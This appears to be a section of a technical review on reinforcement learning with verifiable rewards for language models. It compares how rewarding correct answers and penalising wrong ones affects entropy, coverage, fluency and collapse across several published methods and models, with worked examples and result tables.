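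The update rule suggests how a slow decline could start. Suppose every answer that passes through some position is wrong, and the model gives an ordinary word there a probability of 0.99. Each time the model picks that word, the penalty lowers its logit by 0.01 times the step size. Each time it picks an alternative, the penalty raises the ordinary word's logit by 0.99 times the step size. The two effects cancel on average, because the model picks an alternative only 1% of the time. But in 92% of groups of eight answers, no answer contains an alternative at that position, so the update only lowers the ordinary word's logit. Fluent text therefore depends on rare, large corrections, and it gradually becomes less fluent if anything weakens them.

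### Three models, three outcomes

Training only on correct answers or only on wrong ones harms some starting models much more than others. Tang and colleagues compared positive-only training, negative-only training and DAPO, which uses both kinds of answer, on three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a mathematics model, Qwen3-8B-Base is a general pretrained model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a distilled model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

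| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward rises, but less than with DAPO | Reward rises, but less than with DAPO; similar pass@32 | Largest improvement |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward drops sharply, then recovers; model guesses answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuates without steady progress; some output becomes garbled | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning deteriorates | Reasoning deteriorates, but validation accuracy is higher than with positive-only training | Improves steadily |

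They also tracked accuracy on each problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, positive-only and negative-only training each raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points on more problems than they lowered it by that much. On Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training lowered accuracy on most problems, and negative-only training left accuracy below 10% on most problems.

Tang and colleagues take the pass@32 result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a sign that the benefits of negative-only training are limited to certain models. But the two studies' results for this model differ little. At k = 32 on AIME 2025, Zhu and colleagues measured 34.6% for negative-only training and 32.8% for GRPO, a gap of about half a problem out of 30. The results for the other two models challenge the original finding more seriously.

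These declines are also hard to explain with exact gradients. Both single-sign objectives equal the expected reward up to a constant, so small exact steps on either could not lower the training reward. The declines must come from how training approximates those steps. One possible cause is reusing the same answers for several updates. Tang and colleagues used batches of 512 and mini-batches of 32, which gives 16 updates per batch if both figures count the same thing, compared with four for Zhu and colleagues. Arnal and colleagues predict from theory that penalising older answers concentrates the policy, while rewarding them is comparatively safe.

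Reuse may therefore explain the damage from penalties, but it does not explain the guessing under positive-only training. The guessing probably has more to do with the checker, which accepts lucky guesses as readily as worked solutions. Positive-only training reinforces correct guesses without directly using the wrong ones. Tang and colleagues found that responses became steadily shorter until the model gave only a final answer.

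They attribute the resilience of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the large amount of reasoning data in its pretraining. That cannot be the whole reason, since the distilled model had also learned to reason beforehand and still got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the other two models were allowed 16,384, so their wrong answers could contain four times as many tokens to penalise. Repeating the Qwen3 run with the shorter limit would show whether length contributed to the garbling.

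### New word sequences and new reasoning

Tang and colleagues also asked whether each kind of training made a model repeat earlier solutions or try new ones. They divided the model's output into n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) and measured "sharpening", the share of n-grams that had already appeared in a correct answer during training, and "discovery", the share that had never appeared in any answer.

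Positive-only training produced the most sharpening and the least discovery. Negative-only training did the opposite, and DAPO fell in between. In all three, sharpening increased and discovery decreased as training went on. Tang and colleagues conclude that rewards strengthen existing solutions and penalties encourage the model to explore new reasoning.

The measures support the claim about repetition better than the claim about reasoning. An n-gram can be new because the model tried another method, phrased the same method differently, or wrote nonsense. A random string of symbols would score almost 100% on discovery. The garbled output from Qwen3-8B-Base shows that this is a practical concern with negative-only training.

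Accuracy also affects the sharpening score. A method that produces more correct answers collects more n-grams from them, so its later answers are more likely to match one. Computing discovery only over correct answers would keep nonsense out of that score, and using collections of the same size for each method would remove the effect of accuracy on sharpening.

### How a penalty can concentrate probability

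Garbled text suggests that penalties spread probability too widely. They can also concentrate it on the most likely output, through the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) described this effect for preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Penalising a wrong answer damages the model when the penalty falls on a token that already has a low probability, because the leading token's logit then rises far more than the others. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, penalising the rarest with a step size of 1 raises the leading token's logit by 0.90 and the other two by only 0.05 and 0.03.

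| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.900 | +0.90 | 0.961 |
| Second | 0.050 | +0.05 | 0.023 |
| Third | 0.030 | +0.03 | 0.013 |
| Penalised | 0.020 | −0.98 | 0.003 |

The leading token's probability rises by 0.061, although the penalised token's probability was only 0.020. The rest of the increase comes from the two middle tokens, which lose more than half their probability even though neither was penalised. Entropy falls from 0.43 to 0.20 nats. Penalising the leading token instead would have lowered its probability only from 0.900 to 0.887.

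Preference tuning is especially prone to this effect because the rejected answers usually come from a fixed dataset, and the model may give them very low probability. In RLVR the model generates the wrong answers itself, so most penalised tokens are likely ones. But long answers still contain some unlikely tokens, and repeated updates on one batch can penalise a token again after its probability has fallen. Squeezing may therefore explain why penalties made Llama more certain in Jin and colleagues' experiment, although they did not measure which tokens gained the probability that the penalised tokens lost.

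### Penalties on what correct and wrong answers share

A wrong answer usually contains many correct steps. If a correct answer begins with the same steps, penalising the wrong one also lowers the probability of the correct one. The likelihood of correct answers then rises only slightly during training, or falls, although the algorithm is rewarding them. Deng and colleagues (2025) call this effect lazy likelihood displacement in *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1*.

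This can happen within a single GRPO group. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose all six wrong answers and one correct answer share an opening, while the other correct answer starts differently. The total weight on the shared opening is 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.73, so the update makes it less likely. The correct answer that uses this opening can then lose probability overall, unless its later tokens gain enough to compensate.

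For that group alone, the update is reasonable, because the shared opening succeeded once in seven attempts and the other opening succeeded in its only attempt. But such small counts are poor evidence of how good an opening is. A sound first step may lead to six wrong answers because the model makes mistakes much later, and the penalty is the same wherever the mistake occurred.

If all eight answers share an opening, the weights on it add up to zero under GRPO. Negative-only training has no rewards to cancel the penalties, so every wrong answer further penalises the shared opening. Displacement is therefore a plausible contributor to the decline that Zhu and colleagues observed, and it would explain why a small weight on correct answers helps.

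### A search agent that loses its language

The most detailed record of how such damage develops comes from search agents, models that repeatedly write a search query and read the retrieved documents until they are ready to answer a question. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, using GRPO with five attempts per question and up to four searches per attempt. The reward was the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, measured as an F1 score, or zero if the output broke the required format.

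All three models collapsed with standard GRPO. Wu and colleagues define collapse as reward staying below 80% of its peak for five consecutive steps, after first coming close to that peak. Before this point, answers had begun to mix letters with stray symbols. Later they repeated a single word or character endlessly.

Entropy rose during the garbled phase and fell during the repetitive one, most clearly in the third and fourth searches. The text kept getting worse as entropy fell, so a graph of entropy alone could be mistaken for a recovery. Wu and colleagues suggest that penalties first spread probability widely away from coherent text, and that it then gathered on a few tokens, as in the squeezing effect. They infer this from the outputs and the entropy curve and did not track individual penalties.

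In their measurements, the probabilities of the sampled tokens kept falling as entropy fell, which complicates the account. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average log-probability of its tokens is minus the entropy, so lower entropy should normally come with more probable tokens. The discrepancy may come from how they took the averages, or the text may have come from a slightly different distribution than the one training was scoring.

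Such a gap can exist because most training systems use one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Tang and colleagues found that training with wrong answers widened this gap, and that giving those answers more weight widened it further. Because of the gap, even newly generated answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, and Arnal and colleagues found penalties dangerous under that condition. But the gap could also be a symptom of a policy already drifting towards unlikely text.

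### Testing the imbalance between penalties and rewards

Wu and colleagues found that penalties outweighed rewards for almost all of training. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero across answers, so the imbalance presumably comes from differences in the number of tokens or searches, perhaps because failed attempts run longer. They argue that training repeatedly made coherent but incorrect answers less likely, with too few rewards to keep the model writing coherent text.

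They tested this idea on Qwen2.5-3B by rescaling the rewards so that their total weight equalled that of the penalties, then varying the scale. Equal weight gave the best performance. Giving rewards more weight kept training stable but limited how much the model improved, while giving them less degraded the model's language and eventually led to collapse. Because the experiment changed the balance directly, it provides much stronger evidence than the curves do that the imbalance contributes to the collapse.

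The full method, CalibAdv, also reduces penalties on steps that were probably correct. It treats a document as useful if a successful attempt at the same question retrieved it, and shrinks the penalty on a search in proportion to the share of useful documents it found. By this measure, 44% of the penalised searches on Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct. Human reviewers judged 89 of 100 searches with a perfect score on this measure to be helpful.

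CalibAdv's remaining change is to insert the marker that precedes each stretch of reasoning automatically and leave it out of the update. Every attempt contains this marker, so it receives both rewards and penalties. Its two tokens hit the clip limits 5,486 and 5,433 times, compared with 102 times for the next most clipped token. The limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a rewarded token can reach the upper limit only if its old probability was below 0.83. A required marker should have a probability close to 1. Clipping therefore occurred either when penalties had already cut the marker's probability by more than a fifth, or when the marker was rewarded after its probability had fallen below 0.83.

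The table compares average F1 scores over seven question-answering benchmarks. Deng and colleagues add the likelihood-preserving term to the loss to remedy likelihood displacement. The term stops training from lowering the likelihood of answers with non-negative advantages.

| Model | Standard GRPO | Collapse step | Likelihood-preserving term | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 58 of 205 | 54.7, no collapse | 56.7, no collapse |
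| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.6 | 292 of 410 | No usable model | 52.3, no collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.8 | 40 of 205 | 49.5, no collapse | 51.3, no collapse |

The scores for standard GRPO come from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse, so on two of the models, GRPO had less than a third of the training that CalibAdv had. Much of CalibAdv's lead may come from the extra training steps its stability allowed.

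A model can become much more accurate while some of its output remains garbled. On Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the marker raised the average score from 49.2 to 52.6, and the reduced penalties raised it to 56.3. After both changes, 6.7% of outputs still had a perplexity above 50. Outputs this improbable under the model were almost always nonsense. Balancing rewards and penalties eliminated them but added only 0.5 points to the score.

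A control that halved the penalty on every intermediate search, useful or not, scored 55.1, compared with 56.7 for the full method. Identifying the useful searches helped, but accounts for only part of the method's gain over standard GRPO.

These results come from multi-round tasks in which retrieved documents repeatedly enter the model's context. Wu and colleagues note that training is less stable in these tasks than in single-turn ones, so the sequence of garbling and repetition may not occur in ordinary mathematics training. But the study shows that entropy can rise because a model is losing its ability to write coherently, which makes an entropy curve hard to interpret without samples of the model's text.

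### Penalties on answers the model was confident about

Zhu and colleagues argued that penalties do little harm to text the model is nearly certain of, because the gradient there is small. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, give reasons to doubt this. Their method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), drops answers the model already considers very likely, whether right or wrong. It skips the whole answer if the average log-probability per token exceeds −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86.

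The motivation is a formula for how much a policy has to change when the probability $p$ of one outcome moves by a small amount $\delta$. Measured by KL divergence, the smallest possible change is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Moving a token's probability by half a percentage point therefore changes the distribution about 25 times as much at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. This holds for both increases and decreases, so a penalty on confident text disturbs the policy as much as a reward that changes the probability by the same amount.

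Adam's rescaling removes much of the difference between small and large gradients, so a small gradient may not protect the model from a large update. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why penalties on likely answers are harmful. They also suggest that these penalties make correct steps inside wrong answers less likely, much as in lazy likelihood displacement. They did not test the two explanations separately.

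Experiments with LGPO tested which answers need to be dropped. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. LGPO uses no ratio clipping, so dropping answers was the only safeguard in these runs.

| Answers dropped | Result |
|---|---|
| All very likely answers | Stable |
| Very likely answers with positive advantages only | Collapse |
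| Random answers, at the same overall rate | Collapse within 100 steps |

The second row shows that removing rewards on likely answers did not alone stabilise training. This result fits the search-agent results, in which penalties caused the damage, better than it fits the idea, common in accounts of entropy collapse, that rewards on likely tokens are the main danger.

The two interventions differ greatly in size, which weakens the comparison. In a full LGPO run, the dropped answers contained 24.7% of all training tokens. Of those tokens, 48.9% had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing, 45.1% had a negative advantage, and only 6.1% had a positive one. Dropping only the positive ones would have removed about 1.5% of all tokens, while dropping only the negative ones would have removed about 11%. A run that drops only the penalties would show whether the remaining rewards are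 safe.

GRPO does not always fail when it penalises likely answers. On the same task, it was stable with its usual clipping and two updates per batch. With one update per batch, clipping never acts, and GRPO collapsed even with a small KL penalty. But Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch kept good accuracy and coverage, so GRPO can avoid collapse without clipping.

The size of the penalties may affect whether training becomes unstable. In a group with one wrong answer out of eight, GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, whereas subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.875. When Zhang and colleagues left out this division, removing the clip limits did not destabilise training within 300 steps. They think training stayed stable because the updates were smaller.

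Entropy was also a poor guide to quality in their runs with heavier reuse of answers. With 16 updates per batch, GRPO ended with higher entropy than LGPO (2.21 versus 0.80) but a lower reward (0.66 versus 0.76).

These findings seem to conflict with the single-token analysis, in which penalising likely tokens raises entropy. Tang and colleagues gave such penalties extra weight in one of their methods, but reduced it as training progressed because keeping it for too long could cause a collapse. The two studies are compatible if these penalties are useful early on, when a model is too certain of its mistakes, and become harmful later, when they are still applied to text that is mostly sound.

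### Keeping the signal from wrong answers

Removing all penalties would avoid these problems but bring back the narrowing and guessing seen in positive-only training. Most remedies therefore try to keep some of the information in wrong answers. CalibAdv uses search results to decide which steps to penalise less, and its tests cover only question answering with a Wikipedia search engine. Mathematics has no equally simple sign that an intermediate step was useful.

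LGPO needs only the model's own probabilities, so it can be used on any task with a checker. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Countdown and mathematics with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Over four mathematics benchmarks, LGPO's average accuracy was 26.0% against GRPO's 25.5% on one model, and 34.0% against 33.0% on the other. These gains are small, so the evidence for LGPO is mainly about stability. The scores measure success on single attempts, so they do not show whether LGPO's higher entropy on mathematics helped the models solve a wider range of problems.

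*ResRL* (2026) instead separates out what wrong answers have in common with correct ones, which is the part a penalty is most likely to damage by mistake. Xu and Fang (2026) go further and claim that a positive-only method can do without explicit penalties. This is possible in principle because rewarding one answer already lowers the probability of the others. In practice, such a method would have to avoid both the entropy collapse found by Xiong and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, and the guessing that positive-only training produced in Qwen3-8B-Base.

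## Changing the relative weight of correct and wrong answers

Some methods fall between positive-only and negative-only training. They use both correct and wrong answers but give one kind more weight. If the sign of an update causes the narrowing, entropy and pass@k should shift gradually as the relative weight changes.

Exact gradients predict very little response to the dose. Suppose training gives each correct answer a weight of $\lambda$ and each wrong one a weight of −1. For a single prompt, the expected gradient is then

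$$\lambda\,\nabla P_c - \nabla P_w = (1+\lambda)\,\nabla P_c.$$

Changing $\lambda$ changes the length of the average step but not its direction. Rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of $1/(1+\lambda)$ give the same weights, up to a factor of $1+\lambda$. Negative-only training ($\lambda = 0$) corresponds to a baseline of 1, $\lambda = 0.1$ to a baseline of 0.91, and equal weights to a baseline of 0.5. Experiments that vary the relative weight therefore also vary the baseline, as Chung and colleagues did in experiments where higher baselines kept a bandit policy trying more actions.

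### A tenth of the weight on correct answers

Zhu and colleagues tested one value inside this range, $\lambda = 0.1$, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their Weighted-REINFORCE method. The table compares the method's pass@k, in percent, with that of negative-only training.

| Benchmark | Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
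| MATH | Negative-only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Weighted-REINFORCE | 10.6 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 40.5 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Negative-only | 10.0 | 19.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| AMC23 | Weighted-REINFORCE | 62.0 | 77.0 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| AMC23 | Negative-only | 60.9 | 77.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 | 100.0 |

The small weight on correct answers raised pass@1 by 0.6 to 1.1 points and left coverage almost unchanged. At k = 256, the weighted model solved one more problem than the negative-only model on AIME 2025 and one fewer on AMC23.

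These results cannot show how entropy and diversity vary with the relative weight of correct and wrong answers, because the study has no run that weights the two equally under the same loss. PPO and GRPO train on both kinds of answer, but they are not a substitute for that run because they also normalise advantages and include a KL penalty.

The share of the total weight that comes from correct answers also changes during training, as the model's accuracy changes. With a weight of 0.1 for each correct answer and 1 for each wrong one, a model that gets six of eight answers right has a total weight of 0.6 on correct answers and 2 on wrong ones, so correct answers make up 23% of the weight. The two totals are equal only when about 91% of answers are correct.

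Tang and colleagues included Weighted-REINFORCE as a baseline, using the same three models they had trained on only correct or only wrong answers. Its average accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks was 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than GRPO's and about one point higher than DAPO's. Two of these models had deteriorated when trained only on wrong answers, so even a small weight on correct answers may prevent much of the damage. However, they evaluated each run every five steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, so a decline later in training would not appear in the scores.

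### From a fifth to five times the usual weight

Tang and colleagues tested a wider range of reward-to-penalty ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They multiplied the advantages of either correct or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the other group's unchanged. Together with the unscaled run, this gives five ratios, from 0.2 to 5.

Entropy moved in the direction the single-sign experiments suggest. More weight on rewards lowered entropy, shortened answers and made training reward rise faster, while more weight on penalties had the opposite effects. Validation performance was best when rewards had half their usual weight relative to penalties. Still heavier penalties raised entropy further but made validation performance worse.

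Runs with the same ratio of reward to penalty weights behaved alike. For example, doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties. Tang and colleagues conclude that the ratio matters more than the absolute weights, but their optimiser, AdamW, would produce this pattern almost automatically. Doubling the rewards gives twice the gradient that halving the penalties does, and AdamW cancels this constant factor by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients.

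The effect on entropy is again the opposite of what exact gradients would produce. If these runs used group-normalised advantages, as GRPO does, multiplying the penalties by five makes the expected update three times as large for a prompt with seven correct answers out of eight as for a prompt with one. Without scaling, the two updates are the same size. As in the single-sign runs by Jin and colleagues, the extra weight on easy prompts should make entropy fall faster, but it fell more slowly.

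### Bringing correct answers in gradually

Jin and colleagues varied the weight on correct answers during training. Their method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and leaves the penalties unchanged. They tested three schedules:

- The stage-based schedule keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for the first half of training, then raises it steadily to 1.
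- The epoch-wise schedule raises $\lambda$ in equal steps from 0 in the first epoch to 1 in the last.
- The entropy-guided schedule starts at 0. At each step it raises $\lambda$ by 0.05 if entropy is above a target of 0.2 nats and lowers it by 0.05 if entropy is below the target.

The first two schedules have average weights of about 0.25 and 0.5, so they fall between negative-only training and ordinary GRPO. The table orders the runs by average weight. Entropy is in nats and the other results are percentages. The mathematics columns are averages over five benchmarks.

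| Training | Average $\lambda$ | Entropy | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | Coding, accuracy | Instruction following, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-only | 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| Stage-based | 0.25 | 0.330 | 44.9 | 72.0 | 4.9 | 33.1 |
| Epoch-wise | 0.5 | 0.052 | 45.1 | 72.1 | 6.9 | 31.6 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Positive-only | no penalties | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 10.9 | 28.2 |
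| Entropy-guided | varies | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 | 31.9 |

Entropy falls steadily as the weight on correct answers increases. Pass@64 on mathematics also tends to fall, but the differences between the middle rows are small, and the only large drop occurs when wrong answers are not penalised at all. Accuracy on mathematics is highest at intermediate weights.

Although all the training data was mathematical, the weighting also affects the other two tasks. More weight on correct answers mostly improves coding accuracy but lowers accuracy on instruction following. The best ratio may therefore depend on the kind of task.

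The average weights are for the full schedule, but Jin and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, which may have come before the schedule ended. Each row comes from a single run.

The entropy-guided run provides the clearest evidence that the weight controls entropy. The schedule kept entropy near the target by repeatedly adjusting $\lambda$ in response to it, which could work only if changing the weight could both raise and lower entropy. Entropy can also be controlled through the negative samples. Jin and colleagues mention AEPO, a method from work on the long-context model QwenLong-L1.5, which switches off updates from these samples depending on entropy.

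Models with similar entropy can differ in how many problems they can solve. A run that used an adaptive entropy bonus with the same target of 0.2 nats ended with 43.1% accuracy and 72.1% pass@64, both lower than in the entropy-guided run. Clip-Cov ended with nearly the same entropy as the run with the bonus, but its pass@64 was almost four points higher.

### An apparent contradiction over penalties

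Gu and colleagues report a result that seems to reverse the pattern. They started from REINFORCE, with a weight of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and changed the weights for only one of the two groups at a time. Changing the weights for correct answers raised entropy, and changing them for wrong answers lowered it.

The contradiction disappears once it is clear what they modified. Their parameter $\beta$ does not simply strengthen one side. It makes the weight depend on the share $p$ of correct answers in the group:

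$$A_{\text{correct}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta_{\text{pos}}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta_{\text{neg}}}.$$

Setting both parameters to 0 gives REINFORCE, and setting both to 0.5 gives the closed form of GRPO. The table shows the effect of raising one or both from 0 to 0.5, for an easy prompt and a hard one. Total weight is the advantage multiplied by the share of answers that receive it.

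| Share correct | Modified side | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total reward | Total penalty | Gap between advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Neither (REINFORCE) | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | Rewards | +0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | Penalties | +1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Both (GRPO) | +0.5 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | Neither (REINFORCE) | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
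| 0.2 | Rewards | +2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.2 | Penalties | +1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | Both (GRPO) | +2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Modifying the rewards halves them on the easy prompt and doubles them on the hard one. Modifying the penalties has the opposite effect. Each modification therefore shifts weight between easy and hard prompts, and the total weight on rewards or penalties can rise or fall depending on how many prompts of each kind the training set contains.

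Gu and colleagues explain the entropy results with the covariance formula. Let $\delta$ be the average log-probability of a group's correct answers minus that of its wrong ones. The covariance of log-probability and advantage within the group is then

$$p(1-p)\,\delta\,(A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{wrong}}),$$

so only the gap between the two advantages matters. On the easy prompt, modifying the rewards narrows the gap from 2 to 1.5, which should slow the fall in entropy if $\delta$ is positive. Modifying the penalties widens it to 3, which should speed up the fall. The hard prompt has the opposite effects.

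The outcome for a whole batch depends on whether easy or hard prompts dominate. Gu and colleagues measured this by averaging $p(1-p)\,\delta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ over groups with both correct and wrong answers. The average is positive when the confidence gap $\delta$ on easy prompts outweighs the gap on hard ones. It was positive over the first 20 training steps for all three models they tested, consistent with their entropy results.

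A simpler explanation involves the groups that this analysis leaves out, in which the answers are all wrong or all correct. REINFORCE penalises every answer in an all-wrong group. Under the formula for $A_{\text{wrong}}$, setting $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ above 0 reduces those penalties to zero, which removes all updates on prompts the model never solved. Setting $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ above 0 likewise removes the rewards in all-correct groups, and therefore all updates on fully solved prompts. If these groups account for much of the effect, the results agree with the single-sign experiments, because fewer rewards leave entropy higher and fewer penalties leave it lower.

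The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. The covariance formula also predicts that scaling up all penalties lowers entropy, but Tang and colleagues observed the opposite. Gu and colleagues' coefficient was far smaller for Qwen3-4B (0.0019) than for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.0163), yet the drop in entropy from modifying the penalties was most visible on Qwen3-4B. This comparison is rough because the two models were trained with different batch sizes. Running REINFORCE without the all-correct and all-wrong groups would show how much of the effect comes from them.

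### Productive and noisy entropy

Both modifications improved accuracy, although one raised entropy and the other lowered it. Gu and colleagues therefore distinguish productive entropy, the uncertainty among successful lines of reasoning, from noisy entropy, the uncertainty associated with failed answers. In their view, modifying the rewards preserves productive entropy and modifying the penalties removes noisy entropy.

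Their evidence for productive entropy is that modifying the rewards more strongly steadily reduced the share of training prompts for which all eight answers were wrong. One minus that share is the pass@8 on the training prompts, which measures coverage. An entropy bonus also raised entropy above REINFORCE's level, but it barely changed the share of unsolved prompts and improved accuracy less than modifying the rewards did.

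For noisy entropy, they tracked how much each update raised the log-probability of the correct answers in the batch. This increase became larger as $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ went from 0 to 0.5. They attribute this to weaker lazy likelihood displacement, since smaller penalties on hard prompts do less to lower the probability of steps that wrong answers share with correct ones. At 0.75, the increase was smaller than under REINFORCE, and they suggest this was because the penalties had become too weak to move the model away from common mistakes on hard prompts.

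These measurements support the idea that the value of entropy depends on its source, but they do not separate the two kinds of entropy. The entropy curves combine correct and wrong answers, and the labels depend on whether accuracy improved. Computing entropy separately over correct and wrong answers would test the distinction directly.

Gu and colleagues also tried reversing how the weight on either correct or wrong answers depends on difficulty, while keeping GRPO's usual weighting for the other. Larger rewards on easy prompts lowered entropy, and larger penalties on hard prompts raised it. Both variants were less accurate than GRPO and got worse late in training.

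They take this as proof that the direction of GRPO's weighting matters, but the reversal also added updates from the all-correct and all-wrong groups that GRPO ignores. They extended the curves in a straight line to cover these groups, where the reversed formulas are undefined. With eight answers per group, one variant gives every answer in an all-correct group a reward of about 3.6, and the other gives every answer in an all-wrong group a penalty of about 3.6. GRPO gives these answers zero. The decline in accuracy could come from these large updates, especially since Xiong and colleagues found that all-wrong groups did the most harm under REINFORCE.

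Their method, AsymGRPO, sets the two parameters independently. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B.

| Setting | $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ | $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0 | 0 | 53.7 |
| Rewards modified | 0.5 | 0 | 55.3 |
| Penalties modified | 0 | 0.5 | 54.5 |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.5 |
| Both stronger | 0.7 | 0.7 | 57.1 |
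| AsymGRPO | 0.9 | 0.4 | 59.4 |
| Neighbouring setting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 56.6 |

With the AsymGRPO setting, a correct answer has an advantage of 3.5 when a fifth of the group is correct and 0.29 when four-fifths are. Rare successes therefore count about twelve times as much as common ones, compared with four times under GRPO. AsymGRPO also scored a little over two points higher than GRPO on each of two other models.

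The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about the size of the gain. Raising $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ by 0.1 lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, almost the entire lead over GRPO. Either the method is very sensitive to this parameter or the scores vary a lot from run to run. The study also measured average accuracy rather than pass@k on its benchmarks, so its results don't show whether the extra weight on rare successes widens coverage beyond the training problems.

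### Choosing tokens by probability and by uncertainty

Weighting whole answers treats all their tokens alike, but a reward raises entropy on some tokens and lowers it on others. Tang and colleagues confirmed this for likely and unlikely tokens in the runs described earlier. They also selected tokens from the fifth of positions with the highest entropy and the fifth with the lowest, in correct and wrong answers.

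Entropy fell faster when rewards were larger at positions where the model was uncertain about the next token, while larger rewards at positions where it was confident had little effect. This is compatible with the finding that rewarding unlikely tokens raises entropy, because an uncertain model still samples the more likely tokens more often, so they receive most of the rewards. Entropy can also fall furthest at these positions because it is highest there.

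Larger penalties on high-probability tokens raised entropy, but larger penalties at low-entropy positions made entropy fall faster. This is puzzling because the two groups should overlap heavily, since the model usually produces a high-probability token at a low-entropy position.

The difference may come from rare slips, in which the model samples an unlikely token at a position where it is nearly certain of another. Selecting tokens by entropy includes these slips, but selecting them by probability does not. Penalising a slip changes the logits a lot and pushes probability back to the dominant token. If slips are common enough in wrong answers, this effect could outweigh that of the small penalties on the dominant tokens.

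Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, strengthens the two kinds of update that raise entropy. It multiplies the advantages of the least likely 20% of tokens in correct answers and the most likely 20% in wrong answers. The multiplier starts at 2 and falls by 0.005 per step until it reaches 1 after 200 of the 300 training steps. The last 100 steps are ordinary DAPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the five reasoning benchmarks.

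| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

A3PO scored 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than Weighted-REINFORCE, so choosing which tokens to strengthen appears to help more than changing the weight of whole answers. As before, the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks.

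Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.2% on three mathematics benchmarks with the full method, and 48.3% without its extra rewards on unlikely tokens and extra penalties on likely tokens. Removing only the extra rewards or only the extra penalties gave 50.8% in both cases. The extra rewards therefore contributed as much as the extra penalties, which would be surprising if rewards were harmful in themselves. Keeping the multiplier constant instead of reducing it gave 51.8%. Tang and colleagues attribute that drop to the growing mismatch between the program that generates the answers and the one that scores them.

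### Rewards on answers that are already likely

The earlier example shows why rewards on likely answers are the more plausible source of narrowing. It has one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Positive-only and negative-only training both raise the likelier correct answer's logit by 0.18 on average and the less likely one's by 0.06. After a step of that size, the likelier correct answer is 3.4 times as probable as the other, up from 3 times. This narrowing among correct answers occurs with either sign of update because each answer's average gain depends on how often the model already produces it.

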